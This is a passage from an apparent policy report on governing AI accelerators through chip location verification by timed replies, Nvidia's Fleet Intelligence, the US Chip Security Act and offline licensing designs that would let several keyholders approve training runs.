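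On Demand's customers could easily pay the fee, choose a Xeon model with the feature enabled, or do the same work more slowly on the processor's ordinary cores. Few would risk damaging a server processor, or their relationship with their supplier, to avoid the fee.

The company in the example would have none of these alternatives, because refusing a permit is meant to stop the run. If its accelerators cost \$30,000 each, a refusal would leave \$600 million of equipment idle. The company could spend \$6 million, or 1% of that, on breaking the lock and find it well worth the money. A government that wanted a model for its military could spend much more, and could hire specialists in opening chips.

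Miners had a much smaller incentive for each card, since they could still mine at half speed, but there were many of them and an unlocked card would earn more every day. They quickly exploited Nvidia's mistake. The case shows that a large group of motivated owners will soon find an error and can share the result with everyone who has the same card. It doesn't show how long the limiter would have lasted without that mistake, so it cannot prove that a signed lock always fails.

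The decision to break a lock depends on the consequences of being caught as well as the reward. A cloud provider with a public name, outside auditors and government contracts has far more to lose than an anonymous miner, so the law would deter it from openly breaking one. Smugglers and hostile states have the least to fear from being caught and would be much harder to deter, so stopping them would depend mostly on the hardware.

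The design of the lock also affects how many chips one successful attack unlocks. On Demand ties each licence to one processor, so a copied licence won't work on another. If the company had to open every accelerator to bypass the check, it would repeat the work 20,000 times and destroy some chips. A stolen signing key, or a flaw that software can exploit, would unlock all of them at once. Later proposals for AI chips that stop without a licence therefore have to protect the signing keys and the firmware at least as well as the individual chip.

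## Checking where a chip is by timing its replies

Intel's processors checked their licences regardless of location, but many rules about AI accelerators depend on where the chip is. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have repeatedly evaded the restrictions. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that they brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A chip often passes through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it can be diverted at any of these sales.

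Location verification means checking where a chip is after its sale. The most practical method measures how long the chip takes to reply to a message. It relies on the device identity key that current accelerators have, and on the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

### One timed reply

Suppose the company tells the regulator that its 20,000 accelerators are in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. The regulator runs a trusted server in Singapore, known as a landmark. It checks one chip in four steps:

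1. The server generates a nonce, sends it to the company's data centre and starts a clock.
2. Software on the host computer passes the nonce to the chip.
3. The chip signs the nonce with its device key, and the host sends the signature back.
4. The server stops the clock when the signature arrives, then checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate.

The nonce has to be unpredictable. If a smuggler could guess it, the chip could sign it in advance in China, and an ordinary computer in Johor could return the signature on time.

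If the round trip takes time $t$ and signals travel at speed $v$, the chip's distance $d$ from the server is limited by

$$d \le \frac{v\,t}{2}$$

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about two-thirds of that, 200 km, in glass fibre. Because the signal travels both ways, a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km away through fibre, or 1,500 km through a vacuum.

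| Round trip | Farthest the chip can be, through fibre | Farthest, at light speed in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km |
| 100 ms | 10,000 km | 15,000 km |

The fibre figure is realistic for ordinary internet traffic, but the vacuum figure is safer against a well-funded opponent. Such an opponent could use microwave links, which carry signals through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum.

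Hainan, an island in China's far south, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. If a chip replies to the Singapore server within 10 milliseconds, it can't be in Hainan on either assumption. A reply after 30 milliseconds wouldn't rule out Hainan.

### Delay can only be added

Real replies take longer than the formula's minimum because cables follow roads and coastlines, traffic may pass through a distant exchange, and routers hold messages in queues. The chip also needs time to sign, and a signing time of 5 milliseconds makes the chip appear up to 500 km farther away through fibre. These delays enlarge the circle in which the chip could be, so they cannot make a distant chip look near.

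A fast reply shows that the chip is near the server, but a slow reply might come from a distant chip, a poor connection or an owner deliberately delaying the answer. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, therefore call round-trip time one-sided evidence.

This holds only if the server uses the physical limit. Estimating distance from typical delays instead gives a tighter result, but one that can be wrong in the smuggler's favour. Suppose ordinary traffic in a region covers only half the distance that fibre would allow, so the server treats 10 milliseconds as 500 km. A smuggler with a direct private cable could then be 1,000 km away and still pass. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns about "dark fibre", unused cable that can be rented to avoid the usual congestion and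 detours.

### Several servers

Timing the chip's replies to one server places the chip inside a circle around that server. With several servers, the chip must be inside all the circles, so each additional server can shrink the possible area but never exclude the chip's true position. If two circles don't overlap, one of the measurements must be wrong, or a server isn't where its operator says it is.

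Alpay and Alpay tested this method on rented GPUs. In their first test, they obtained reply times from a machine in Sofia to 30 landmarks. The smallest circle of possible locations had a radius of 3,168 km, which ruled out cities such as New York, Mumbai and Tokyo but not Reykjavik. This shows only which continent the machine was probably on.

They then used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices, to time connections to a machine with an Nvidia B200. Of the 169 devices that obtained a reply, one reported a time that was physically impossible for its registered location, so they discarded it. The remaining timings placed the machine within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named and ruled out all 11 false locations. The closest device received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, so the machine was at most 79 km from it. For a V100 with no landmark that close, the timings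 placed it only to within 270 km.

These tests timed the host computer's network connection and did not require the GPU to sign the timed message. They therefore show how precisely timing can locate the host, but they do not establish where the GPU is.

### The early case for a software check

In 2024, IAPS compared three ways of locating a chip. GPS can be accurate to about 3 metres, but its signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre, and an attacker can fake them with equipment costing about \$200. A chip could also report nearby phone masts, Wi-Fi routers or its internet address, but attackers can manipulate these too. Delay-based checks are accurate only to within about 10 to 1,000 km, but they are much harder to fake and probably need no new hardware on the chip.

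According to IAPS, showing that a chip is not in a restricted country is much easier than finding an arbitrary chip anywhere in the world, which still required solutions to several technical problems. IAPS illustrated this with real timing data for Japan and China. It considered a software-only solution to the easier problem feasible in the near future, and estimated that it would cost less than \$1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

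Later cost estimates are higher. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an IAPS estimate that the landmark network would need 100 to 500 new servers at about \$25,000 each per year, for an annual total of \$2.5 million to \$12.5 million. A demonstration on H100s used servers from Google's cloud, so existing infrastructure might reduce the cost. Even the highest estimate is small compared with the \$600 million cost of the company's accelerators.

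IAPS recommended a central registry listing each chip's identifier, buyer and expected location, so that the regulator would know which chips should be replying. The regulator could then look for chips that had stopped replying or whose delay had suddenly changed, either of which might mean that somebody had moved them. A change in delay is a reason to investigate but does not prove smuggling, because it can also happen when a network operator changes its routes.

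### CSET's comparison

The most thorough comparison of methods is a 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Feldgoise explained it to Tavenner. The report compares five categories of method, the last of which has three main types.

| Category | What it involves | Meets all four criteria |
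|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the site | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends hardware to an inspector | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the hardware on camera | No |
| Inventory management tools | Software keeps a record of the owner's chips | No |
| Geolocation by GPS | Satellite signals | No |
| Geolocation by network topology | The networks the chip connects to | No |
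| Geolocation by ping | Timed replies to trusted servers | Yes |

CSET's four criteria are that a method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The rejected methods all fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. Video inspections, for example, are hard to secure. Avellar warns in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a 2026 IAPS report, that owners could stage an inspection or generate the footage with AI.

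CSET then compared the two methods that qualified, physical inspections and timed checks, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Timed checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. CSET still described the limitations of timed checks as serious and recommended physical inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results.

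Timing replies costs less than sending an inspector, who has to travel to each site and count the chips. If one server checked each of the company's 20,000 chips once a day, it would process a reply about every four seconds, and checking a second data centre nearby would cost little more.

The size of the benefit is less certain. Feldgoise says nobody knows how many chips smugglers divert, because the known cases are only part of the trade, and nobody can know how much smuggling the checks would deter. Varying the assumptions across millions of scenarios makes the ranking of the two methods more reliable, but the ranking still depends on the ranges the researchers chose for those assumptions and on how they modelled smugglers' behaviour.

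Accuracy is also limited to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to CSET, as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). With that precision, the regulator could distinguish Malaysia from China but could not reliably determine whether the company's chips were in Johor or had moved across the strait to Singapore.

### What Nvidia has built

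In December 2025, Nvidia announced an optional service for monitoring data-centre GPUs. Customers install a program on their own servers. The program sends information about power use, temperature, errors and configuration to an online portal, but cannot change a GPU's settings. Nvidia said that its GPUs have no kill switches or hardware tracking technology.

The press reported that month that Nvidia had also privately demonstrated a location feature. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, the feature estimates a chip's position from delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and it depends on the GPU's confidential computing functions. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) adds that Nvidia planned to offer it on Blackwell first and was considering options for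 Hopper and Ampere.

The monitoring service became generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence, free of charge. Nvidia lists support for Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but lists attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin, where its attestation service checks each GPU daily or on demand.

The missing attestation matters for Hopper because that generation includes the H100, which Shenzhen vendors have sold openly, according to Transformer. The H100 can sign attestation reports, but Fleet Intelligence doesn't use them. A Hopper owner could therefore alter the open-source agent to keep reporting GPUs that are no longer in the building.

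Participation is no longer voluntary for everyone. In November 2026, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) reported that cloud providers in the region had to enrol to get official partner status, which gives them preferred access to Nvidia's chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced wider changes to its export compliance. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the new rules require all neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

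Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs at that point. That is less than a quarter of the number smugglers may have taken into China in two years. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for companies that ignore it.

It is unclear how Fleet Intelligence now establishes location. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not specified the method that audits will use. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), a Vietnamese summary of an article in The Register, describes a package of measurements, including network delay, that the chip signs before the software sends it to Nvidia. The landmark has to measure the delay itself. If the owner's computer does it, the chip's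 signature proves little, because the chip would sign a false figure too.

Nvidia's cloud service receives the monitoring data, and the customer sees it in a dashboard. It is less clear whether Nvidia receives location data, which Tom's Hardware reported is not sent automatically by every customer that uses the software. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under the new requirement, the records support audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls.

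This arrangement gives an outside auditor or an international body no direct access, so they would have to rely on Nvidia, which sells the chips, or on the American government. With a landmark network, the regulator, the auditor and the international body could each run their own servers, send their own nonces and calculate the distance themselves, without sharing any secret. The company's software would only have to pass their messages to the chip.

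### Ways round the check

A chip replies only when it is running and connected. Avellar notes that timed checks reveal little during shipping and storage, when smugglers typically divert chips. According to Erich Grunewald, an IAPS researcher quoted in Transformer, a shell company usually imports the GPUs legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. The regulator would learn that the chips had stopped replying, or had never replied, but not where they were.

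The owner can also unplug the network cable or block the landmark's messages. Some owners have good reasons to isolate their machines, and ordinary failures can also stop a chip from replying. If 1% of the company's chips were offline in a given month, the regulator would have 200 cases to explain. It would need inspectors to find out whether those chips were in a repair shop or in Shenzhen, so Avellar recommends using delay checks first and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

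A more determined smuggler could extract a chip's private key and have a computer in Johor sign every nonce promptly while the chip itself ran in China. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) identifies this as the main weakness of existing ping-based methods.

A smuggler who has to destroy a chip to read its key gains nothing, because the key can only hide the chip it came from. The smuggler needs to get the key without breaking the chip, for example by measuring the chip's power use, exploiting a software flaw or stealing a copy of the key at the factory. Any of these methods could hide thousands of chips if the smuggler could repeat it cheaply.

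An attacker can relay messages without stealing a key. As in the TEE.fail test, a machine in China could answer with a signature from a genuine GPU in Malaysia, but a registry would show that the certificate belongs to the wrong GPU. Relaying a nonce meant for the chip in China through a computer in Malaysia doesn't work either, because the round trip to China would still delay the reply.

Relaying is more dangerous when the identity key is in a separate component, such as Google's Titan chip. If somebody removed the accelerators but left that component in its original data centre, its replies would still arrive on time. This is harder to do with Nvidia's H100 because its key is on the same piece of silicon as its computing circuits.

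Finally, a chip's location reveals little about how it is used. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could serve an American company or belong to a training cluster whose operator has ties to China. It would pass the location check either way. The US government introduced separate rules on remote access in November 2026, but a landmark cannot detect violations of them.

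### Recognizing a chip by its physical quirks

Tee and Happel propose identifying GPUs by a hardware fingerprint instead of a key. No two chips are manufactured exactly alike, and small differences in their behaviour might identify them. Tee and Happel re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in what they call small-scale tests.

Alpay and Alpay describe one such fingerprint. A GPU has many processing blocks, called streaming multiprocessors, and some are farther from a given part of memory than others. The researchers' program measures how long each block takes to read from different memory addresses, which produces a map of delays. On an RTX 5090 that ran at full load for six hours, the map typically varied by only 0.09 clock cycles.

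The experiments covered five rented GPUs: a V100, an H200, an RTX 5090, an RTX PRO 6000 and a B200. The 100% accuracy figure comes from only two of them. The program matched every measurement from the RTX 5090's 170 blocks and the RTX PRO 6000's 188 blocks to the right chip.

But these are different products, with different numbers of blocks and different amounts of fast memory. If the company replaced some of its accelerators, it would probably use others of the same model, so the regulator would have to distinguish 20,000 chips from the same production line. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that their comparison doesn't establish that this is possible, and cite earlier research on chips of the same model. A six-hour test also cannot show whether the fingerprint survives years of wear.

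Even if every chip has a unique and stable fingerprint, an owner who has measured a chip once can copy the map, which is a table of numbers. The regulator would also have to be sure that its own program was taking the measurements on the real GPU, even though the owner controls the host computer.

The other problem is that Alpay and Alpay time the network connection separately from the fingerprint. They argue that the fingerprint stops relaying, because a GPU elsewhere would not produce the right map. But a full memory sweep on the B200 takes about 2.5 seconds, and a relay to China and back would add only tens of milliseconds. Storing the timing and fingerprint results in one certificate shows that nobody has altered them since, but not that they came from the same place. A secure version would need a fingerprint test quick enough to fit inside the timed reply, with a new challenge each time.

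### Location checks against the six requirements

| Requirement | Timed location check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Met on chips that sign with their own key | Depends on the key staying secret |
| Proof of state | Partly met | Adds an approximate position to the firmware report |
| Refusal | Not met | A chip in the wrong country keeps working |
| Several signatories | Not met | Several parties can each check the position, but the chip needs nobody's approval |
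| Expiry | Not met | The evidence goes out of date, with no effect on the chip |
| Resistance to the owner | Partly met | The owner cannot fake a shorter distance without the key, but can stay silent |

Avellar describes such mechanisms as ways to detect violations, which then require investigation and enforcement. The software Nvidia has shipped fits this description because it only reads data.

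IAPS describes a separate addition to the location check called "region locking", which would make a chip stop working, or lose some of its speed, if nobody could verify its location. Printer makers already use a simple version, in which a cartridge bought in one region does not work in a printer from another. The chip would need firmware that withheld its main functions until it received a valid location certificate, and IAPS leaves the design of this firmware to others.

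Location checks could help the keyholders somewhat even without region locking. Before the regulator and the auditor signed a permit for a training run, they could require all 20,000 accelerators to reply from Johor on the same day. This would stop the company from counting chips it had already sold or moved. But the company could still start the run on current chips without the permit.

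## The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is a bill in the US Congress that would require checks on whether exported AI accelerators have illegally reached China or another prohibited country. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House in May 2025, and by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill. It could make location checks, which Nvidia has so far imposed only as its own policy, a legal requirement. But drafts since July 2025 state that the bill does not direct the government to require kill switches, which disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area.

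### Nineteen months in Congress

Senator Tom Cotton's matching Senate bill is dated 8 May 2025, a week before Huizenga's House bill, the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The House bill had eight original sponsors, four from each party, including Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. Huizenga also drafted the Act as an amendment to what appears to have been that year's defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*), but the amendment did not become law.

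The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*, which lists no later vote by the full House. Supporters turned instead to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

In July, *Tech* (2026), a news item reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill would include the Chip Security Act. The package would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which restricts sales of the most advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act, which presses allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The Senate had not started debating the defence bill, because a vote to begin had failed the day before. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House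 Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, reported that the House version had nothing comparable to the Senate's proposed export ban.

Support grew in November, after Democrats won control of the next Congress and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly left his post. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (Korea Times, 2026) reported that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised to work to keep the chip provisions in the final bill. The Trump administration had given technical advice on some of the measures but had not endorsed them.

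Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose agreement the measures needed. He agreed on 3 December, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported a day later. Her sources said that the three bills had changed minimally. On the same day, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first procedural step towards a vote on a larger package that may include the defence bill. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, quotes him as saying that the text would have to come out that weekend because government funding runs out on 11 December.

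As of 4 December, the Chip Security Act was not law, and congressional leaders had not released its final text. It could still fail with the rest of the package, since senators disagree about funding for the war with Iran. Negotiators can also remove a chip measure late in the process, as they did in 2025 with the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for AI chips. They dropped it after Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it with White House support. The Chip Security Act seems to have passed the stage at which the GAIN AI Act was dropped.

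### Which chips, and which checks

Huizenga (2026) offered a full version of the bill on 28 June 2026, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, as an amendment to what appears to be the House defence bill. It identifies the products it covers by the Commerce Department's export classification numbers, mainly 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. It also covers functionally equivalent products, but only if the maker designed or marketed them for data centres. The bill excludes central processing units (CPUs) and chips whose main function is to direct network traffic. It would therefore cover Nvidia's H100 but not an Intel or AMD CPU in the same server.

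The requirement applies when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. Chips in the United States are exempt, so the bill would not affect the example company's 20,000 accelerators if it kept them in Texas. Accelerators already in Johor would apparently need no new check until they were resold, though Commerce could still verify where they were.

The bill defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include measures that have nothing to do with the chip itself:

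- Somebody can periodically audit or count the chips at the site that the US government approved.
- A company based in the United States, its subsidiary, or another organization that Commerce considers reliable can periodically attest that all of the chips are accounted for.
- The chips can send timed replies to a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware.
- Commerce can accept another method that shows "with significant confidence" that a chip has not illegally reached a destination of concern.

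In the second option, an attestation is a company's statement about its chips, whereas elsewhere the term means a report that a chip signs. Commerce would first have to find that an American company had continuous and secure control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal. This option would suit a cloud provider that runs accelerators in its own buildings abroad.

Commerce may also set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could require timed replies from a new reseller in Southeast Asia and accept yearly statements from a large American cloud provider. An exporter could therefore comply with the bill without using any of the hardware features in current accelerators, which makes the label "chip security" misleading.

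A "destination of concern" is any country under a US arms embargo, including China, or any other country the Commerce Department names. Commerce would have to require a way to tell whether a chip has illegally reached one of these countries, which is a narrower requirement than tracking the chip's location. The check would not have to detect a company secretly moving its accelerators from Johor to Singapore, or a Chinese customer renting them over the internet.

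### The timetable

If the president signed this version on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have the following deadlines:

1. By 29 July 2027, 210 days after signature, it would report to Congress on the mechanisms it planned to require, having consulted chip companies, security experts and academics.
2. By 27 September 2027, after 270 days, it would publish draft regulations.
3. By 31 December 2027, it would issue the final rule and require a mechanism for covered exports.
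4. By 31 December 2028, and then once a year for three years, it would assess whether to strengthen the mechanisms.
5. Within two years of completing an assessment, it could require the stronger mechanisms.

The timetable gives Commerce about three months between the draft regulations and the final rule to gather comments and revise the text. The subject is technical and affects most of the industry, so a delay would not be surprising.

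Under the first requirement, Commerce may use only techniques that are feasible on the day the law takes effect, so it could not require a method that became feasible later. The requirement also applies only to the extent that it is consistent with Commerce's report to Congress. If that report recommended audits alone, Commerce would apparently have no duty to require timed replies.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) cost estimate *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) covers the version of the bill that the House committee approved in March. CBO expects Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to need ten more employees at an average of \$240,000 a year, or \$12 million in total from 2026 to 2031. Ten people with regulations and licence applications to process could not visit many data centres, so exporters and their customers would have to do most of the checking, and BIS would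 mostly review what they sent.

### How the bill changed

The version that Huizenga introduced, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), was shorter and in several respects stricter.

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Every covered chip must have a mechanism for location verification before export | A mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether the chip has illegally reached a destination of concern |
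| Accepted methods | Software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms, with no examples | Audits, company statements, timed replies and other methods that Commerce accepts |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Reporting diversion | Commerce must require it | Commerce may require it |
| Stronger mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require those it finds appropriate |
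| Kill switches and geofencing | No mention | Commerce has no instruction to require them |

Under the 2025 bill, a licence holder had to promptly report to Commerce any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The 2026 text lets Commerce choose whether to require reports, but a reporting rule could cover more cases. Commerce could require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, after allowing reasonable time for repairs.

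The difference matters if, for example, 200 of the company's 20,000 accelerators stop replying. Under the 2025 bill, the company could have argued that their silence was not credible information. Under the 2026 text, if Commerce used its power, the company would have to restore contact with the 200 chips, account for them some other way, or report them. This rule would be better for catching smugglers if Commerce adopted it and had the staff to follow up on the reports.

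Both versions of the bill would also let Commerce keep a record of each covered chip, including its location and current user, much like the registry that IAPS recommended. The 2025 version would require only licence holders to supply this information. The 2026 version adds anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or guarding an exported chip.

The June 2026 text drops the parts of the study of future mechanisms that were most relevant to multi-keyholder authorization. The 2025 bill told Commerce to examine "workload verification", which means checking what a chip computes, and ways to modify the functions of illegally acquired chips. Workload verification could have helped an auditor tell an approved training run from an unapproved one, and modifying the functions of such chips is close to a remote lock. Commerce may still examine any other method it considers appropriate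 against unauthorized use.

### The case for the bill

In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast argued that a country that exports advanced AI chips needs confidence that they won't reach the Chinese military. Supporters also argue that the bill could expand trade. Both versions let Commerce recommend looser export rules for chips that have security mechanisms, so a country that now struggles to obtain licences might receive more chips if the United States could check where they went.

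According to CBO, the version of the bill that the committee approved could accept on-site audits and legal attestations as well as location trackers. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill a day before the committee vote, described a stronger bill that would require chip manufacturers to adopt technical measures against smuggling.

Huizenga and his fellow Republican John Moolenaar linked the bill to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan recommended that the government and industry explore using location verification features to make sure advanced chips are not in countries of concern. The bill goes further by setting deadlines for regulations. Huizenga also said the bill had benefited from the administration's technical help and from industry feedback.

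### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

Foster gave the magazine a different account, saying that when he raised the measures in technical discussions with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. As a sponsor, Foster has an interest in making the bill look practical, but Nvidia's decision to make neoclouds abroad use Fleet Intelligence supports his account.

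The two accounts may refer to different standards. Nvidia can probably locate a cooperative customer's chips. Nobody has publicly shown that a timing check works at scale against an owner who tries to defeat it, so "untested" is a fair description of that harder task. "Infeasible" is a less persuasive objection to the 2026 text, because Commerce could accept audits, and companies have long counted their equipment.

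Nvidia publicly objected to control more than to tracking. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that Nvidia's chips had no kill switches or backdoors (hidden ways in) and should not have them. He argued that a built-in way to disable chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments, since nobody could guarantee that only the right people would find it. He did not object to software that customers knowingly choose to run. Nvidia has since gone further, and its new policy requires tracking software for some customers.

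Nvidia has also softened its tone towards Congress. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reports that the company expressed confidence in Congress and the administration to decide which chips may go to countries of concern. Nvidia made the statement three days before Huang testified to Scott's committee, so it may reflect political pressure as much as a change of mind.

### China's questions about the H20

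The Chinese government has treated American proposals to track chips as a security threat. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in advanced chips. Nvidia denied that the H20 had any backdoor, and Reber published his post within a week.

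Beijing had an interest in making the accusation because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. But a buyer can reasonably worry if the seller's government can force the seller to add functions through firmware that only the seller can sign. Nvidia still has sales to lose in China. According to Eastland, the company made \$2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026, although it has told investors to expect no revenue from the country.

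The clause on kill switches already appears in a U.S. Congress draft dated 15 July 2025, about two weeks before China summoned Nvidia, so Congress did not add it to calm this dispute. The industry feedback that Huizenga mentioned is a more likely explanation.

### The clause on kill switches

Under two separate clauses in the June 2026 text, the bill does not direct Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or location checks that would need physical changes to the hardware. The final text may differ, but the sources who told Eastland of "minimal changes" gave no reason to expect that these clauses were removed.

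The clause covers a permit that two of three keyholders must sign, because an accelerator that will not start a training run without the permit loses functionality whenever the keyholders refuse to sign. It also covers the region locking that IAPS described and any usage licence that slows a chip once the licence expires. The main bill in Congress on AI chip security therefore leaves out the ability to refuse a training run, which multi-keyholder authorization would need.

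The clause limits what the bill instructs Commerce to do, but it does not ban kill switches. Another clause preserves Commerce's existing enforcement powers under export law, and Commerce could in principle use those powers to make a lock a condition of an export licence. Chip companies would probably challenge such a condition, and could cite the first clause as evidence that Congress had considered kill switches and declined to ask for them. A later Congress could also amend the law.

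Advocates of multi-keyholder authorization might still welcome the bill as a first step, because keyholders would need a reliable list of chips before they could control any of them. The bill would let Commerce create one for exported accelerators and require companies to keep it accurate. But Commerce alone would hold the list. In the example, an American regulator might have access to it, while the auditor and the international body would have no right to see it. The list also would not have to include accelerators inside the United States, where a company could train a model without any of these checks.

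Others could see the sequence as a reason for caution. Once every exported chip must reply to a government server, a rule that shuts off chips that don't reply would require less new machinery. This is a reasonable concern about timed replies, but it doesn't apply to audits or company statements, which give the government no channel to the chip.

The most useful part of the bill for keyholders may be the assessment due after two years. Commerce would have to examine methods that prevent tampering with chips and estimate what it would cost to defeat them on a large scale. Bypassing a check on all 20,000 accelerators would cost the company \$1 million at \$50 a chip, but \$1 billion at \$50,000 a chip, which is more than the accelerators are worth. Keyholders need a figure like this to judge any lock, and manufacturers have little reason to publish one. However, Commerce may put part of its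 report in a classified annex, which the auditor and the international body might never see.

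## Designs for chips that stop without a licence

Since January 2024, researchers have been publishing designs for chips that stop working without a licence, though the Chip Security Act would not direct the government to require such chips. The designs differ mainly in how much new hardware they need. Offline licensing could begin as a firmware update for accelerators already in data centres. Embedded off-switches would need new chips. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would add a second processor and a sealed enclosure to each accelerator.

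### Offline licensing

Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a current signed licence, which it can check without a network connection. Two think-tank reports from January 2024 set out the idea, one by Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation and the other, *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the three parts of the RAND design. A licence states how much work the chip may do, a meter measures that work, and a throttling action slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. The meter could count elapsed time, energy, arithmetic operations or data moved to memory. The throttling action could stop the whole chip or restrict a single function, such as memory transfers.

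CNAS proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where required, a valid licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. CNAS expected leading chip firms to need 18 months to 4 years to develop this. It also proposed using a firmware version in the meantime on chips exported to places with a high risk of smuggling.

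Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out what firmware could do without any new hardware. Each licence is a small file that contains a number of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's circuits), the ID of one chip and a licence number. The chip uses it as follows:

1. When the chip starts, or when it has used up a licence, it looks in its memory for another.
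2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, and that the signature is valid.
3. If no licence passes, the chip asks for one and does no computing.
4. If a licence passes, the chip permanently records its number and then adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and returns to step 1.

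In step 4, the chip records the number before it adds the allowance. Otherwise, the owner could cut the power between the two actions and use the same licence again.

Petrie's sample licence allows $10^{15}$ clock cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use that up in about a week.

To give the regulator, the auditor and the international body joint control, the firmware would store three public keys and require two valid signatures in step 2. Petrie similarly suggests that several regulators, or a fraction of them such as two-thirds, sign each licence, so that a thief could not unlock chips with one stolen key. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) also says that licences could require agreement among several governments and companies. O'Gara and colleagues list how to design such a system as an open question.

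Petrie's licence specifies a chip and an amount of work, but not which job the chip runs, so the keyholders would approve a week's use of the company's accelerators for any purpose. If they learned of a dangerous training run, they could stop it by not renewing the licences.

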